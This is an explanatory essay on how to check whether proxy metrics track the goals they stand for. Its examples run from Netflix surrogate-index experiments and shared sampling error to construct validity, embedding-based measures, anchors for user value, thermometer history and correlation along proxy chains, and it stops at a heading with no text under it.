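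Other tests have had poor results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, that varied how many adverts listeners heard. Estimates from a range of observational methods were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. The experts generally preferred surrogates learned from experiments. They also warned that a surrogate index can give confidence intervals that are too narrow, because the intervals leave out the chance that the assumptions are false.

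### Netflix's check on 200 experiments

The largest public check of a surrogate index is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms. The experiments compared 1,098 test arms, or versions, with a control. The researchers used each user's first 14 days of data to predict the average of the same metric over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction and the actual average led to the same statistical conclusion (significantly positive, significantly negative or neither).

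The two agreed about 95 percent of the time. Of the arms that met the index's criterion for launch, 79 percent also had a significant positive effect at 63 days (*precision*). Of the arms with a significant positive effect at 63 days, 65 percent met the criterion (*recall*). No arm that met the criterion was significantly harmful at 63 days.

The 95 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant. Someone who called every result inconclusive would have agreed 79 percent of the time. The published figures also conflict. About 86.5 percent of the index results were not significant, compared with 79 percent of the 63-day results, so at least 7.5 percent of the conclusions must differ and agreement can't exceed 92.5 percent.

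The proxy is also part of the goal, since the first 14 days count towards the 63-day average. If the estimated daily effects were independent and equally variable, the 14-day and 63-day averages would still correlate at about 0.47. Netflix could have compared days 1 to 14 with days 15 to 63 to test whether early effects predict later ones. The overlap is harmless for launch decisions if Netflix's goal is the 63-day average, though two months is short for a company that wants subscribers to stay for years.

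Zhang and colleagues argue that the index is worth using even though it misses a third of the successes. Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week experiments to make up for the misses, but a shorter cycle could in theory let it run up to 300 percent more. The argument holds only if extra experiments take few resources and teams have enough good ideas left to test.

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed from experience that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, the goal metric itself measured early.

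But the exceptions include changes to content quality, which is a problem for a service that ranks shows by watch time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the level in the comparison group. Facebook removed several quality safeguards, including its demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. A short experiment would have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

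### Errors that the proxy and the goal share

Across many experiments, estimated effects on a proxy and on the goal can correlate even when none of the changes tested has any effect. Suppose the streaming service runs 100 such experiments, and watch time and retention correlate at 0.6 among individual subscribers. In some experiments the group with the new ranking will happen to contain more keen viewers, and it will show both higher watch time and higher retention. In others the control group will happen to contain more of them, and both measures will be higher there. An analyst who plots the 100 pairs of estimated effects will find a correlation of about 0.6, as if changes that raise viewing also raised retention.

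With *n* people in each group, an estimated effect has a sampling variance of 2*σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance among individuals. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.6 among individuals, the sampling errors in their estimated effects have a covariance of 2 × 0.6 × *σ*₁*σ*₂/*n*. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviations of the two errors cancels *n* and leaves a correlation of 0.6. So when all the true effects are zero, larger experiments don't reduce this false correlation, and more experiments only make the estimate of it more precise.

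When some effects are real, the estimates mix the two relationships:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors.

The mixture can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the true effects on viewing and retention correlate at −0.3, because clickbait raises viewing and lowers retention. If the sampling variance is four times the variance of the true effects, the estimated effects correlate at +0.42. With experiments 16 times as large, the estimated correlation falls to −0.12.

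Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show the problem in 96 comparisons at Netflix. They drew smaller samples from each experiment and plotted the effects on a short-term metric against those on a long-term one. The slope was about 50 percent steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million, and most companies have far fewer users than that.

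Any team with user-level data can check whether shared sampling error contributes to the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the goal. The team randomly reshuffles which users count as treated in its old experiments, then recalculates both sets of effects. The reshuffled effects are zero on average, so any correlation that remains comes from shared sampling error.

### Correcting for shared error

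The simplest correction is to estimate the sampling covariances from data on individual users and subtract them from the covariances of the estimated effects. In the clickbait example, if the sampling variances are 1, the sampling covariance is 0.6 and the true variances are 0.25, the estimated effects have variances of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.525. Subtracting 1 from each variance and 0.6 from the covariance leaves variances of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.075, which gives the true correlation of −0.3.

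Bibaut and colleagues found that subtraction reduced the bias in the Netflix covariances by about 63 percent. They measured bias against the same correction applied to the full samples, so the result shows that the method gives similar answers with less data, but is weaker evidence that those answers are right. Subtraction in this form also assumes that the sampling covariance is the same in every experiment. A second method, the jackknife, avoids this assumption by pairing each user's data with an average over everyone else in the experiment, but it requires much more computing.

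The analyst can randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves, estimate the effect on watch time in one half and the effect on retention in the other, and then correlate the two estimates across experiments. The halves contain different people, so their chance errors are unrelated. Each estimate uses only half the data, so it is noisier. This noise pulls the correlation towards zero, and the analyst has to adjust for that separately.

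A team can also directly test its rules for deciding which changes to launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compared rules on 123 past Netflix experiments by estimating how much each would have added to the long-term metric in total, and Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result. The test needs to use one group of users to decide whether to launch a change and a different group to measure its effect. In a study of an online retail platform, *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) found that using the same customers for both more than doubled the apparent gain from one method, from 0.249 to 0.562.

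Provenzano also argues that removing shared error can make it harder to choose the best of several proxies. In his example, proxy A is better than proxy B because its true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the goal's, compared with 0.8 for B. Shared sampling error adds 1.0 to A's measured covariance and 0.4 to B's, giving totals of 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Removing the shared error exactly keeps A ahead but shrinks the gap to 0.2, while the noise from having few experiments stays the same. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

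This works only if proxies that share more error with the goal also tend to be better proxies. Provenzano tested that on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, using split halves to measure how well each proxy's effects matched the goal's. The rank correlation between that match and shared error was 0.65. In simulations based on the same data, ranking without correction put 82 percent of pairs in the right order, and the methods that removed the shared error entirely did worse. When he reran the simulation with no shared error, the uncorrected method fell to 60 percent and all but one of the corrections beat it.

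The evidence comes from one company, and no individual difference between methods on held-out experiments was statistically significant. Estimated effects on the goal, profit up to four weeks after the experiment, were also noisy, with true effects accounting for only about 10 percent of their variance. Still, although an uncorrected correlation may help in choosing among proxies, it is unsafe for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

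Sometimes a company can measure the goal in every experiment but too imprecisely to rely on it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows how to combine that measurement with a proxy (a "north star" is the goal metric). The weight on the goal grows with the size of the experiment. With the settings from Chou's simulations, the formula puts about 93 percent of the weight on the proxy with 1,000 users in each group and about 11 percent with 20,000. A team needs past experiments to estimate these weights, and shared error can distort them too.

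### The PROXIMA score

Some teams would like a single number for how reliable a proxy is. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, offers one with three parts:

- *Effect correlation (C):* the correlation *ρ* between effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, rescaled as (*ρ* + 1)/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- *Directional accuracy (DA):* the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign.
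- *Fragility rate (FR):* the share of user segments in which the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

The score is 0.6*C* + 0.2*DA* + 0.2(1 − *FR*).

Amudala tested it on 80 simulated experiments, 50 from an advertising data set and 30 from a video app. Judged by the long-term outcome, launching was the right decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones. The best proxy rose in all 80, so launching whenever it rose gave the right decision in 98.4 percent of cases, averaged over the two data sets. Always launching, without checking a proxy, would have scored the same.

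Another problem is that the advertising experiments are 50 random slices of a single trial. Everyone in the treatment group had the same treatment, so the true effect is the same in every slice, and the correlation of 0.42 between estimated effects on visits and on purchases can come only from sampling error. Amudala acknowledges that random slices don't capture the variety of real experiments, but they also can't show whether treatments with larger effects on visits have larger effects on purchases.

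The formula can also score a useless proxy higher than real ones. A number that always rises by a random amount, in every segment, whatever the company does, has zero correlation with the long-term outcome, so its *C* is 0.5. In the video data, it would get 29 of 30 directions right and would rarely count as fragile, so it would score about 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best real proxy.

Checking segments is a good idea, because a proxy can work for new subscribers and fail for heavy viewers. But PROXIMA compares the proxy's effect in each segment with the overall long-term effect, when it should use the long-term effect in the same segment. Suppose a ranking change raises retention overall but lowers it among heavy viewers. If watch time also falls among heavy viewers, PROXIMA marks the segment as fragile even though the proxy is right about them, and if their watch time rises, it fails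 to flag that the proxy is wrong. Comparing effects within each segment takes a lot of data, and some segments will show opposite signs by chance.

A fairer test of any proxy would measure how often relying on it leads to rejecting changes that turn out to be harmful, and would compare the resulting decisions with launching every change and launching none. This test needs a set of experiments that includes a good number of failures.

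### What the available experiments allow

The number of past experiments limits which of these methods a team can use. An experiment counts only if it measured both the proxy and the goal, and the experiments should test the same kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking. They also note that teams tend to stop obviously bad changes early, which leaves few failures to learn from in long experiments.

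Even among the relevant experiments, a few with unusually large effects can dominate the result. Provenzano estimates that, for a typical proxy, his 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally influential ones.

The table below gives intervals for an observed correlation of 0.8 between effects. They assume each experiment measures its effects without error, so real intervals will be wider. The row boundaries are rough.

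| Past experiments | 95% interval | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Treat the proxy as unverified. Use an early version of the goal or a surrogate index for now, and start a long experiment. |
| 1 to 9 | Too wide to be useful | Write down the effect that the proxy predicts, then compare it with the measured one. A clear miss counts against the proxy, but a few hits don't validate it. |
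| About 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | Test one proxy chosen in advance, correct for shared error, and report the interval. Don't fit an index. |
| About 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | Estimate *R*² and the surrogate threshold effect. Launch on the proxy alone only above the threshold. |
| About 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | Compare several proxies, and test launch rules on users who played no part in choosing them. |
| 300 or more | 0.76 to 0.84 | Combine a few proxies into an index, check it by segment, and keep some long experiments running to test it. |

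## Testing a proxy when the goal has no direct measure

All of those methods need some experiments that measured the goal. If the streaming service wants subscribers to *value* what they watch, not just keep paying, no such experiment exists, because nobody can observe value directly. Surveys, star ratings and viewing logs all reflect it imperfectly, and none is accurate enough to correct the others. Analysts can still work out how a true measure of value would behave and check whether the proxy behaves that way.

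### Testing a proxy against a theory

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of this approach in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They call a property such as anxiety a *construct*. A theory connects the construct to other properties and to things people can observe, and Cronbach and Meehl call these connections a *nomological network*. The theory can be rough, but it must predict something observable, and other people must be able to see how it does so.

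"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Further results favour anxiety. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they count against ambition as an explanation.

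Correlations can also help estimate upper and lower limits on how much of a test score reflects the intended property. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84 percent. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively estimate that creativity accounts for at least 36 percent. The lower limit is less certain than the upper one because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

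When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the property, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The test's developer can easily blame the theory or the experiment instead of the test. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data from anyone who changes the test or the theory after a failure. They also put the burden of proof on the test, so a negative result from a sound study should stop people using it until someone resolves the conflict.

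### Agreement that comes from the method

Suppose a company's new well-being questionnaire correlates at 0.80 with an established one. The correlation might come from well-being or from a source of error that affects both questionnaires, such as employees' wish to please their employer.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. The company could measure trust in management as a second property, and use an interview with an outsider on another day as a second method for both.

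Suppose that well-being and trust are unrelated, that the two methods share no errors, and that 20 percent of the variance in every score is random error. The other 80 percent comes from the property being measured and the method used. In one version, the property contributes 16 percent and the method 64 percent, and in the other these shares are reversed. The correlation between two scores is then the total share of variance they have in common.

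| Scores compared | What they share | Mostly method | Mostly property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two well-being questionnaires | Property and method | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Well-being by questionnaire and by interview | Property | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Well-being and trust, both by questionnaire | Method | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Well-being by questionnaire, trust by interview | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The company can use the middle rows to tell which version it is in, but not the agreement between the two questionnaires, which is equally good in both versions.

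Real data sometimes look like the "mostly method" column. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren judged one another's character and took a word-association test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
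| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, almost as highly as their reliabilities allow. This is weak evidence that courteous children are honest, because the children were probably reporting how much they liked each classmate. Their courtesy ratings correlate at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the test, and those scores correlate just as highly with the honesty ratings.

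The word-association test is also very unreliable, which lowers every correlation that involves it. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this. The correction raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy to 0.27 and the correlation between peer-rated courtesy and honesty to 0.91, so unreliability explains only part of the gap.

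Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a matrix like this:

1. Different methods of measuring the same property agree well enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They agree better than measures that share neither property nor method.
3. They agree better than measures of different properties that share a method.
4. The properties relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

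Studies often fail even the second requirement. In one, peer ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, and ratings of effort correlated at 0.40 with an objective measure of effort. These correlations would be respectable on their own, but the ratings of intelligence correlated as strongly with the measure of effort as with the measure of intelligence.

The best personality data they could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves on 22 traits and were also rated by teammates and assessors. Thirteen traits passed a rough statistical version of the second requirement in all three comparisons. Even so, trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46).

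Passing all four requirements is only limited evidence that a proxy tracks its goal. An investigator can show that a well-being score differs from trust in management, but the score might still measure income. The methods must also be prone to different errors. If employees think the interviewer reports to their boss, they may flatter the company in the interview too.

### Groups that should differ and outcomes that should not

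In a *known-groups* test, an investigator compares groups that ought to differ in the property the proxy stands for. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. The two groups' scores differed. If they hadn't, there would have been strong reason to doubt the scale. A perfect separation would also have been a reason for doubt, because some members dislike the church and some people who don't attend admire it.

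Deliberately changing something tests a proxy better than comparing existing groups does. If applicants' personality scores shift a great deal when an examiner tells them to look good to an employer, the scores can't mainly reflect how those people usually behave. Similarly, if coaching raises pupils' marks on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the higher marks reflect a real change. If it raises only the marks, the test is a poor measure of how well they think.

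An investigator should also look for outcomes that the property cannot affect. If the proxy predicts one of these, something else is influencing the score. Suppose the streaming service calculates a value score for new shows from finished episodes, repeat viewing and shared links. It might make these predictions in advance:

| Prediction | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|
| People give a show higher value scores if they later tell an interviewer it was worth their time | Scores barely differ between people who say yes and no |
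| Among people who like a show equally, scores don't depend on spare time | People with long free evenings score much higher |
| Stopping autoplay from starting episodes nobody chose doesn't lower the score | The score falls sharply, though interviewees are just as satisfied |
| The score for a new show doesn't predict how much someone watched before its release, once spare time is allowed for | It predicts earlier viewing well |

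The last prediction uses an impossible effect, since enjoying a new show can't change how much someone watched last year. If the prediction failed, the exact problem would be unclear, because the score might reflect lasting tastes. But the failure would show that viewing habits influence the score, and that anyone attributing the score to the show needs to rule them out first.

### The Proxy Presumption

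Researchers who analyse text now face this problem on a large scale. A language model can turn a document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar documents. Researchers often compare two embeddings by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Some treat a low similarity as a measure of novelty, creativity or bias.

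Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "measurement by renaming" in *The Proxy Presumption*. They argue that the embedding mixes the property with topic, style, length and authorship, and that nobody can separate them using unlabelled text alone.

Their argument has a simple form with two hidden factors. Suppose each paper's novelty *c* and its use of fashionable jargon *z* are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Define

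*a* = (*c* + *z*)/√2 and *b* = (*c* − *z*)/√2.

The factors *c* and *z* are also independent and standard normal, so a model that produces text from them can generate the same documents with the same probabilities as one that uses *a* and *b*. If an algorithm learns only from the documents, they give no basis for reporting *c* instead of *a*, which has a correlation of just 0.71 with novelty. Other mixtures of the two factors fit the documents equally well and can have any correlation with novelty, including zero. The full proof extends this to any number of factors.

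The proof supports only the conclusion that text alone can't show whether a measure of this kind is contaminated. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that every such measure is contaminated, but a particular embedding might isolate novelty by luck or good design. Establishing that would take outside evidence, such as experts' ratings.

Even an embedding that separated the factors perfectly could still mislead. Suppose it had one part for a paper's ideas, with length 1, and another for its topic, with length 3. Two papers on the same topic with unrelated ideas would have a cosine similarity of (0 + 9)/10 = 0.9, while two papers with the same idea in unrelated fields would have a similarity of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. A measure that treats low similarity as novelty would therefore rate an idea borrowed from another field as far more novel than a new idea on the same topic. Comparing only the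 parts for ideas would avoid this error, but cosine similarity might still be the wrong way to compare them.

Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social properties in text.

| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition independent of the measure | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Expert review of the content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
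| Agreement with an independent measure | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Distinct from topic, style and similar influences | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Causal methods to separate out other influences | 0 | 14 | 3 |

As in the other surveys of validity evidence, the papers often checked whether a measure gave consistent results but rarely whether it measured what it was meant to. Even the reliability figure is too high, because the review gave one paper full credit for a test that found its measure unstable. Li and colleagues don't report that a second person coded the papers independently, and their review covers only what the papers reported.

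They also say the review documents researchers reusing nearly identical similarity measures for different and sometimes contradictory properties. Psychologists call this the *jangle fallacy*, treating one thing as two because it has two names. But the review doesn't count such cases, and going by the notes on each paper, many of the 17 papers rely on human labels or on questioning a language model. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers do little validation, but weak evidence that they keep reusing one measure under different names.

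#### The Construct Validity Protocol

Li and colleagues propose a procedure in three phases. Researchers first define the property, list the influences that might contaminate its measure, and collect documents that experts consider high, low or borderline in the property. They then design the measure to reduce those influences, for example by replacing people's names with placeholders or removing the parts of the embedding that predict topic.

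Researchers can also use *counterfactual neutralisation*. A language model rewrites each document to remove the property while keeping the topic, and the researchers subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. This could work well for removing an author's claims of novelty. But it assumes that the language model can detect novelty and remove nothing else, which is close to what the researchers are trying to establish.

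In the third phase they report the evidence on up to five "validity cards":

1. *Stability:* the score hardly changes with a similar embedding model or a reworded prompt.
2. *Convergence:* it agrees with an independent measure, such as experts' ratings.
3. *Distinctness and added value:* topic, style and length don't explain the score, and it improves predictions of a human label beyond what they achieve.
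4. *Known groups:* it separates the high and low examples from the first phase.
5. *Outside outcomes:* it predicts what the theory says it should, and ideally fails to predict something it shouldn't.

Li and colleagues applied cards 1 and 3 to a score for gratitude in Reddit comments. Agreement across eight versions of the score was 0.85, where 0.75 usually counts as good. On card 3, length and style accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in the score, but features meant to represent topic accounted for 78 percent. Those features and the style measures together could be used to identify the grateful comment in a random pair 96.6 percent of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3 percent.

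The 78 percent may overstate the contamination by topic. The topic features came from word counts, and the clearest examples of gratitude were comments like "Thanks!!", so words that express gratitude probably counted as topic. Researchers have to decide what is contamination before they can test for it, and a poor decision can make a good measure fail. The gain in prediction is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the score was already an estimate of the human label it helped predict. The example shows that researchers can carry out two of the cards, but nobody has yet shown that the whole protocol produces better measures.

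### Inferring value from an anchor

Social media companies record clicks, replies and shares, but don't know which posts people are glad to have seen. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, looked for one action whose meaning they thought they knew and used it to interpret the others. They call this action an *anchor*. For Twitter's notifications they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the notification:

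P(valued | pressed "See less often") = 0.

In an invented example, Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. They press the button on 50 of the 500 they don't value and on none of the others, so they reject 10 percent of unwanted notifications. Users retweet from 100 notifications and press the button on one of these. If the same 10 percent rate holds after a retweet, about 10 of the 100 were unwanted, so a notification that leads to a retweet has a 90 percent chance of being valued. If users press the button on 4 of 100 notifications that they reply to, the same calculation gives a 60 percent chance for replies.

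In this simple version, the estimate is 1 minus ten times the rejection rate. It reflects only how rarely people press the button, so only the anchor justifies calling it "value." The assumption that users value half the notifications matters less, because changing it to 80 percent would raise the estimates to 96 percent for retweets and 84 percent for replies without changing their order.

The method also needs three assumptions about the anchor:

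- Pressing the button depends on value, whatever else the user has done.
- Pressing it doesn't cause the other recorded actions.
- Once someone has pressed it, their earlier actions that made pressing more or less likely reveal nothing more about value.

Before using the anchor, the analyst has to model how people behave. Suppose users press the button on 8 of 100 notifications they click. If they reject 10 percent of unwanted notifications this way, 80 of the 100 were unwanted, and a click is a bad sign. But people may need to look at a notification before deciding that they dislike it, so they may reject a larger share of the unwanted ones they click. If that share is 20 percent, only 40 were unwanted, and a clicked notification has a 60 percent chance of being valuable.

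Milli and colleagues found this problem in Twitter's data. When their model ignored the relationship between clicking and pressing the button, it estimated a 32 percent probability of value given a click, below the 50 percent they had initially assumed. Including the relationship raised the estimate to 65 percent. In the final model, the probability was 84 percent for following a link and 93 percent for replying. For a long session in the app, it was 91 percent if the notification had brought the user there and 64 percent if the user was already in the app.

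To estimate how value affects clicking, they compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough estimate and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise clicking for reasons other than value.

The final results are plausible, which wasn't guaranteed, because the rejected models gave implausible results on the same data. But Milli and colleagues revised the model because its first results looked wrong, then judged the revision by whether its results looked plausible. Cronbach and Meehl would ask for new data to test the revised model. Milli and colleagues recommend comparing the score with what users say they value, but didn't do so in this work.

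The anchor also needs checking. They point out that people press "favourite" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, not only to show that they value it. Someone might also value a football result but still want fewer alerts about football. The company could interview people who have just pressed the button and ask why.

### Thermometers before there was a temperature scale

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes). Scientists wanted fixed points, such as boiling water, to put all thermometers on one scale. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer that already works.

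Agreeing on two fixed points didn't solve the problem, because liquids expand differently between those points. Lecture notes from NYU compare thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To find out which is right, you need to know how a liquid's volume changes with temperature, which you can't learn without already knowing the temperature.

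Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists escaped this circle. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other instead of asking which one gave the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is reliable, small differences in construction shouldn't change its readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different pressures, so he preferred air thermometers.

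Regnault's test could rule out an instrument without anyone knowing the true temperature, but it couldn't prove one right, because a set of broken thermometers that always read 20 degrees would agree perfectly. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes such agreement as a minimum condition and says that scientists still had to judge when it was good enough. Regnault's tests also went only to about 340 °C and, as other NYU notes point out, never established that air expands evenly with temperature.

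Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. People start with a measure they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Cronbach and Meehl had described a similar process for temperature. People got their first idea of temperature from touch, and they accepted mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. But mercury thermometers agreed with each other better than people did, and their readings had simpler relationships with melting points and gas pressure. A theory of moving particles later explained why, and people now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch.

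Cronbach and Meehl think intelligence tests came to be trusted in the same way. Alfred Binet's test was first accepted because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, but by 1955 psychologists would trust the test over a few teachers who called a high-scoring child stupid. This example is weaker than the thermometer, whose readings fitted precise laws about gases and melting points. When a test and a teacher disagree, it is less clear which is wrong.

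Measures can legitimately support each other when they could easily have disagreed and are unlikely to share the same errors. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang notes that the methods used by Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as his own, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. But one method used the time an object took to cool and another used the expansion of air, so their results would have been unlikely to match if both had been badly wrong.

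Corrections to a proxy must also improve its agreement with evidence that nobody used to tune it. If a streaming service retunes its value score until it matches a survey, the match is no longer evidence for the score. The match becomes informative again if the retuned score also predicts what new subscribers tell an interviewer, or which shows people miss when the service removes them. The service must also be willing to replace the survey if evidence suggests that it measures value poorly.

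### Borsboom's causal view

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that this approach treats evidence for validity as validity itself. In their view, a test is a valid measure of a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, whether or not anyone has compared the thermometer with other instruments.

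A proxy can correlate with a goal without measuring it. In a primary school with pupils aged five to eleven, taller children tend to read better, because children grow and get better at reading as they get older. Height would therefore correlate with teachers' ratings of reading, with vocabulary and with scores on a reading test. It would also pass a known-groups test that compared older classes with younger ones. But learning to read doesn't make anyone taller, so height isn't a measure of reading.

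A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that a good network would reveal this mistake. It would predict that reading scores differ among children of the same age and rise after teaching, and height would fail at least the second test. Borsboom's definition also specifies what makes a measure valid but not how to find out, so the evidence still has to come from comparisons and experiments. The definition does give investigators a reason to favour experiments that change the property over more correlational studies.

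The definition is harder to apply to goals that people assemble from several parts. An index of social status may combine education and income, but status as the index defines it doesn't cause someone's income. Well-being might work the same way, if it is a summary of health, friendships and satisfaction rather than one condition that causes all three. In that case, the company should state what goes into its score, give reasons for the weights, and check that each part is measured well, rather than ask whether the score detects a hidden quantity.

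### Why much validation is weak

Other critics accept construct validity but say that few researchers test it properly. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that researchers rarely work out how valid their measures are, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) adds that researchers often mistake reliability for validity. This fits the reports of missing evidence that Flake and Fried cite, as well as Li and colleagues' review.

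A vague prediction is easy to confirm. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.14 is statistically significant, though it accounts for just 2 percent of the variance. A researcher who predicted only "a positive correlation" can count it as support.

A successful prediction is also weak evidence if a rival explanation predicts the same result. Suppose a prediction has an 80 percent chance of success if the score measures well-being and a 60 percent chance if it measures only a wish to please. A success then raises the odds in favour of well-being by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If the prediction has only a 5 percent chance under the rival explanation, a success raises the odds by a factor of 16. It would take almost ten independent successes of the first kind to provide as much support.

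Cronbach and Meehl anticipated some of this in 1955, when they complained that test developers were offering elaborate rationalisations as validation. They wanted researchers to state the degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid, but doubted that a single number could usually express it. Validity is easiest to quantify, as Schimmack urges, with several independent measures and a theory specific enough to predict the size of the correlations. When the theory is vaguer, upper and lower limits like those for the creativity test may be the most anyone can defend.

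Until there is good evidence for a test, they would use it at most as a source of suggestions to check by other means. By that standard, the streaming service could use its value score to choose which shows to ask subscribers about, but not which shows to put at the top of their screens.

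## Testing a chain of proxies

The streaming service relies on a series of proxies, or a *proxy chain*, although it has been treating watch time as a single stand-in for retention. Engineers tune the ranking to raise the number of clicks that a model predicts. They want clicks because people who click go on to watch, viewing because they expect viewers to stay, and retention because it suggests that people value the service. Even if different teams have tested different links, all with good results, a ranking that gets more clicks can still lose subscribers.

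### What two good correlations guarantee

Suppose clicks correlate at 0.7 with viewing, and viewing correlates at 0.7 with retention. If the two links have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the end-to-end correlation between clicks and retention can lie anywhere in the range

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

For two links of 0.7, that is 0.49 plus or minus 0.51, or −0.02 to 1.

The range is so wide because neither link says anything about how clicks relate to retention among people who watch equally much. Statisticians call the strength of that relationship the partial correlation. If it is *p*, then

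end-to-end correlation = *r*₁*r*₂ + *p* × √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)),

and *p* can be anything from −1 to 1.

Two positive links guarantee a positive end-to-end correlation only if *r*₁² + *r*₂² is greater than 1. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* shows that if one link is 0.6, the other must exceed 0.8. In its simulated data, the links are 0.68 and 0.70, but the end-to-end correlation is −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same could happen to the streaming service. Suppose viewing is the sum of boredom and enjoyment, which are unrelated and vary equally. If clicks reflect only boredom and retention reflects only enjoyment, each correlates with viewing at 0.71, but clicks and retention are uncorrelated.

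Good Morning America retells a real example from baseball. Among New York Yankees who batted regularly, players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs. But players with more triples tended to have fewer home runs, probably because fast runners hit triples and strong batters hit home runs.

*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) calculates how strong the links must be to guarantee a chosen end-to-end correlation, which is useful when each link comes from a different study. If two links each have a correlation of *r*, the guaranteed minimum is 2*r*² − 1, so guaranteeing 0.5 requires a correlation of about 0.87 at each link. Few proxies correlate that strongly, and most of the correlations reported for the FDA's surrogate markers were lower.

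### The product rule

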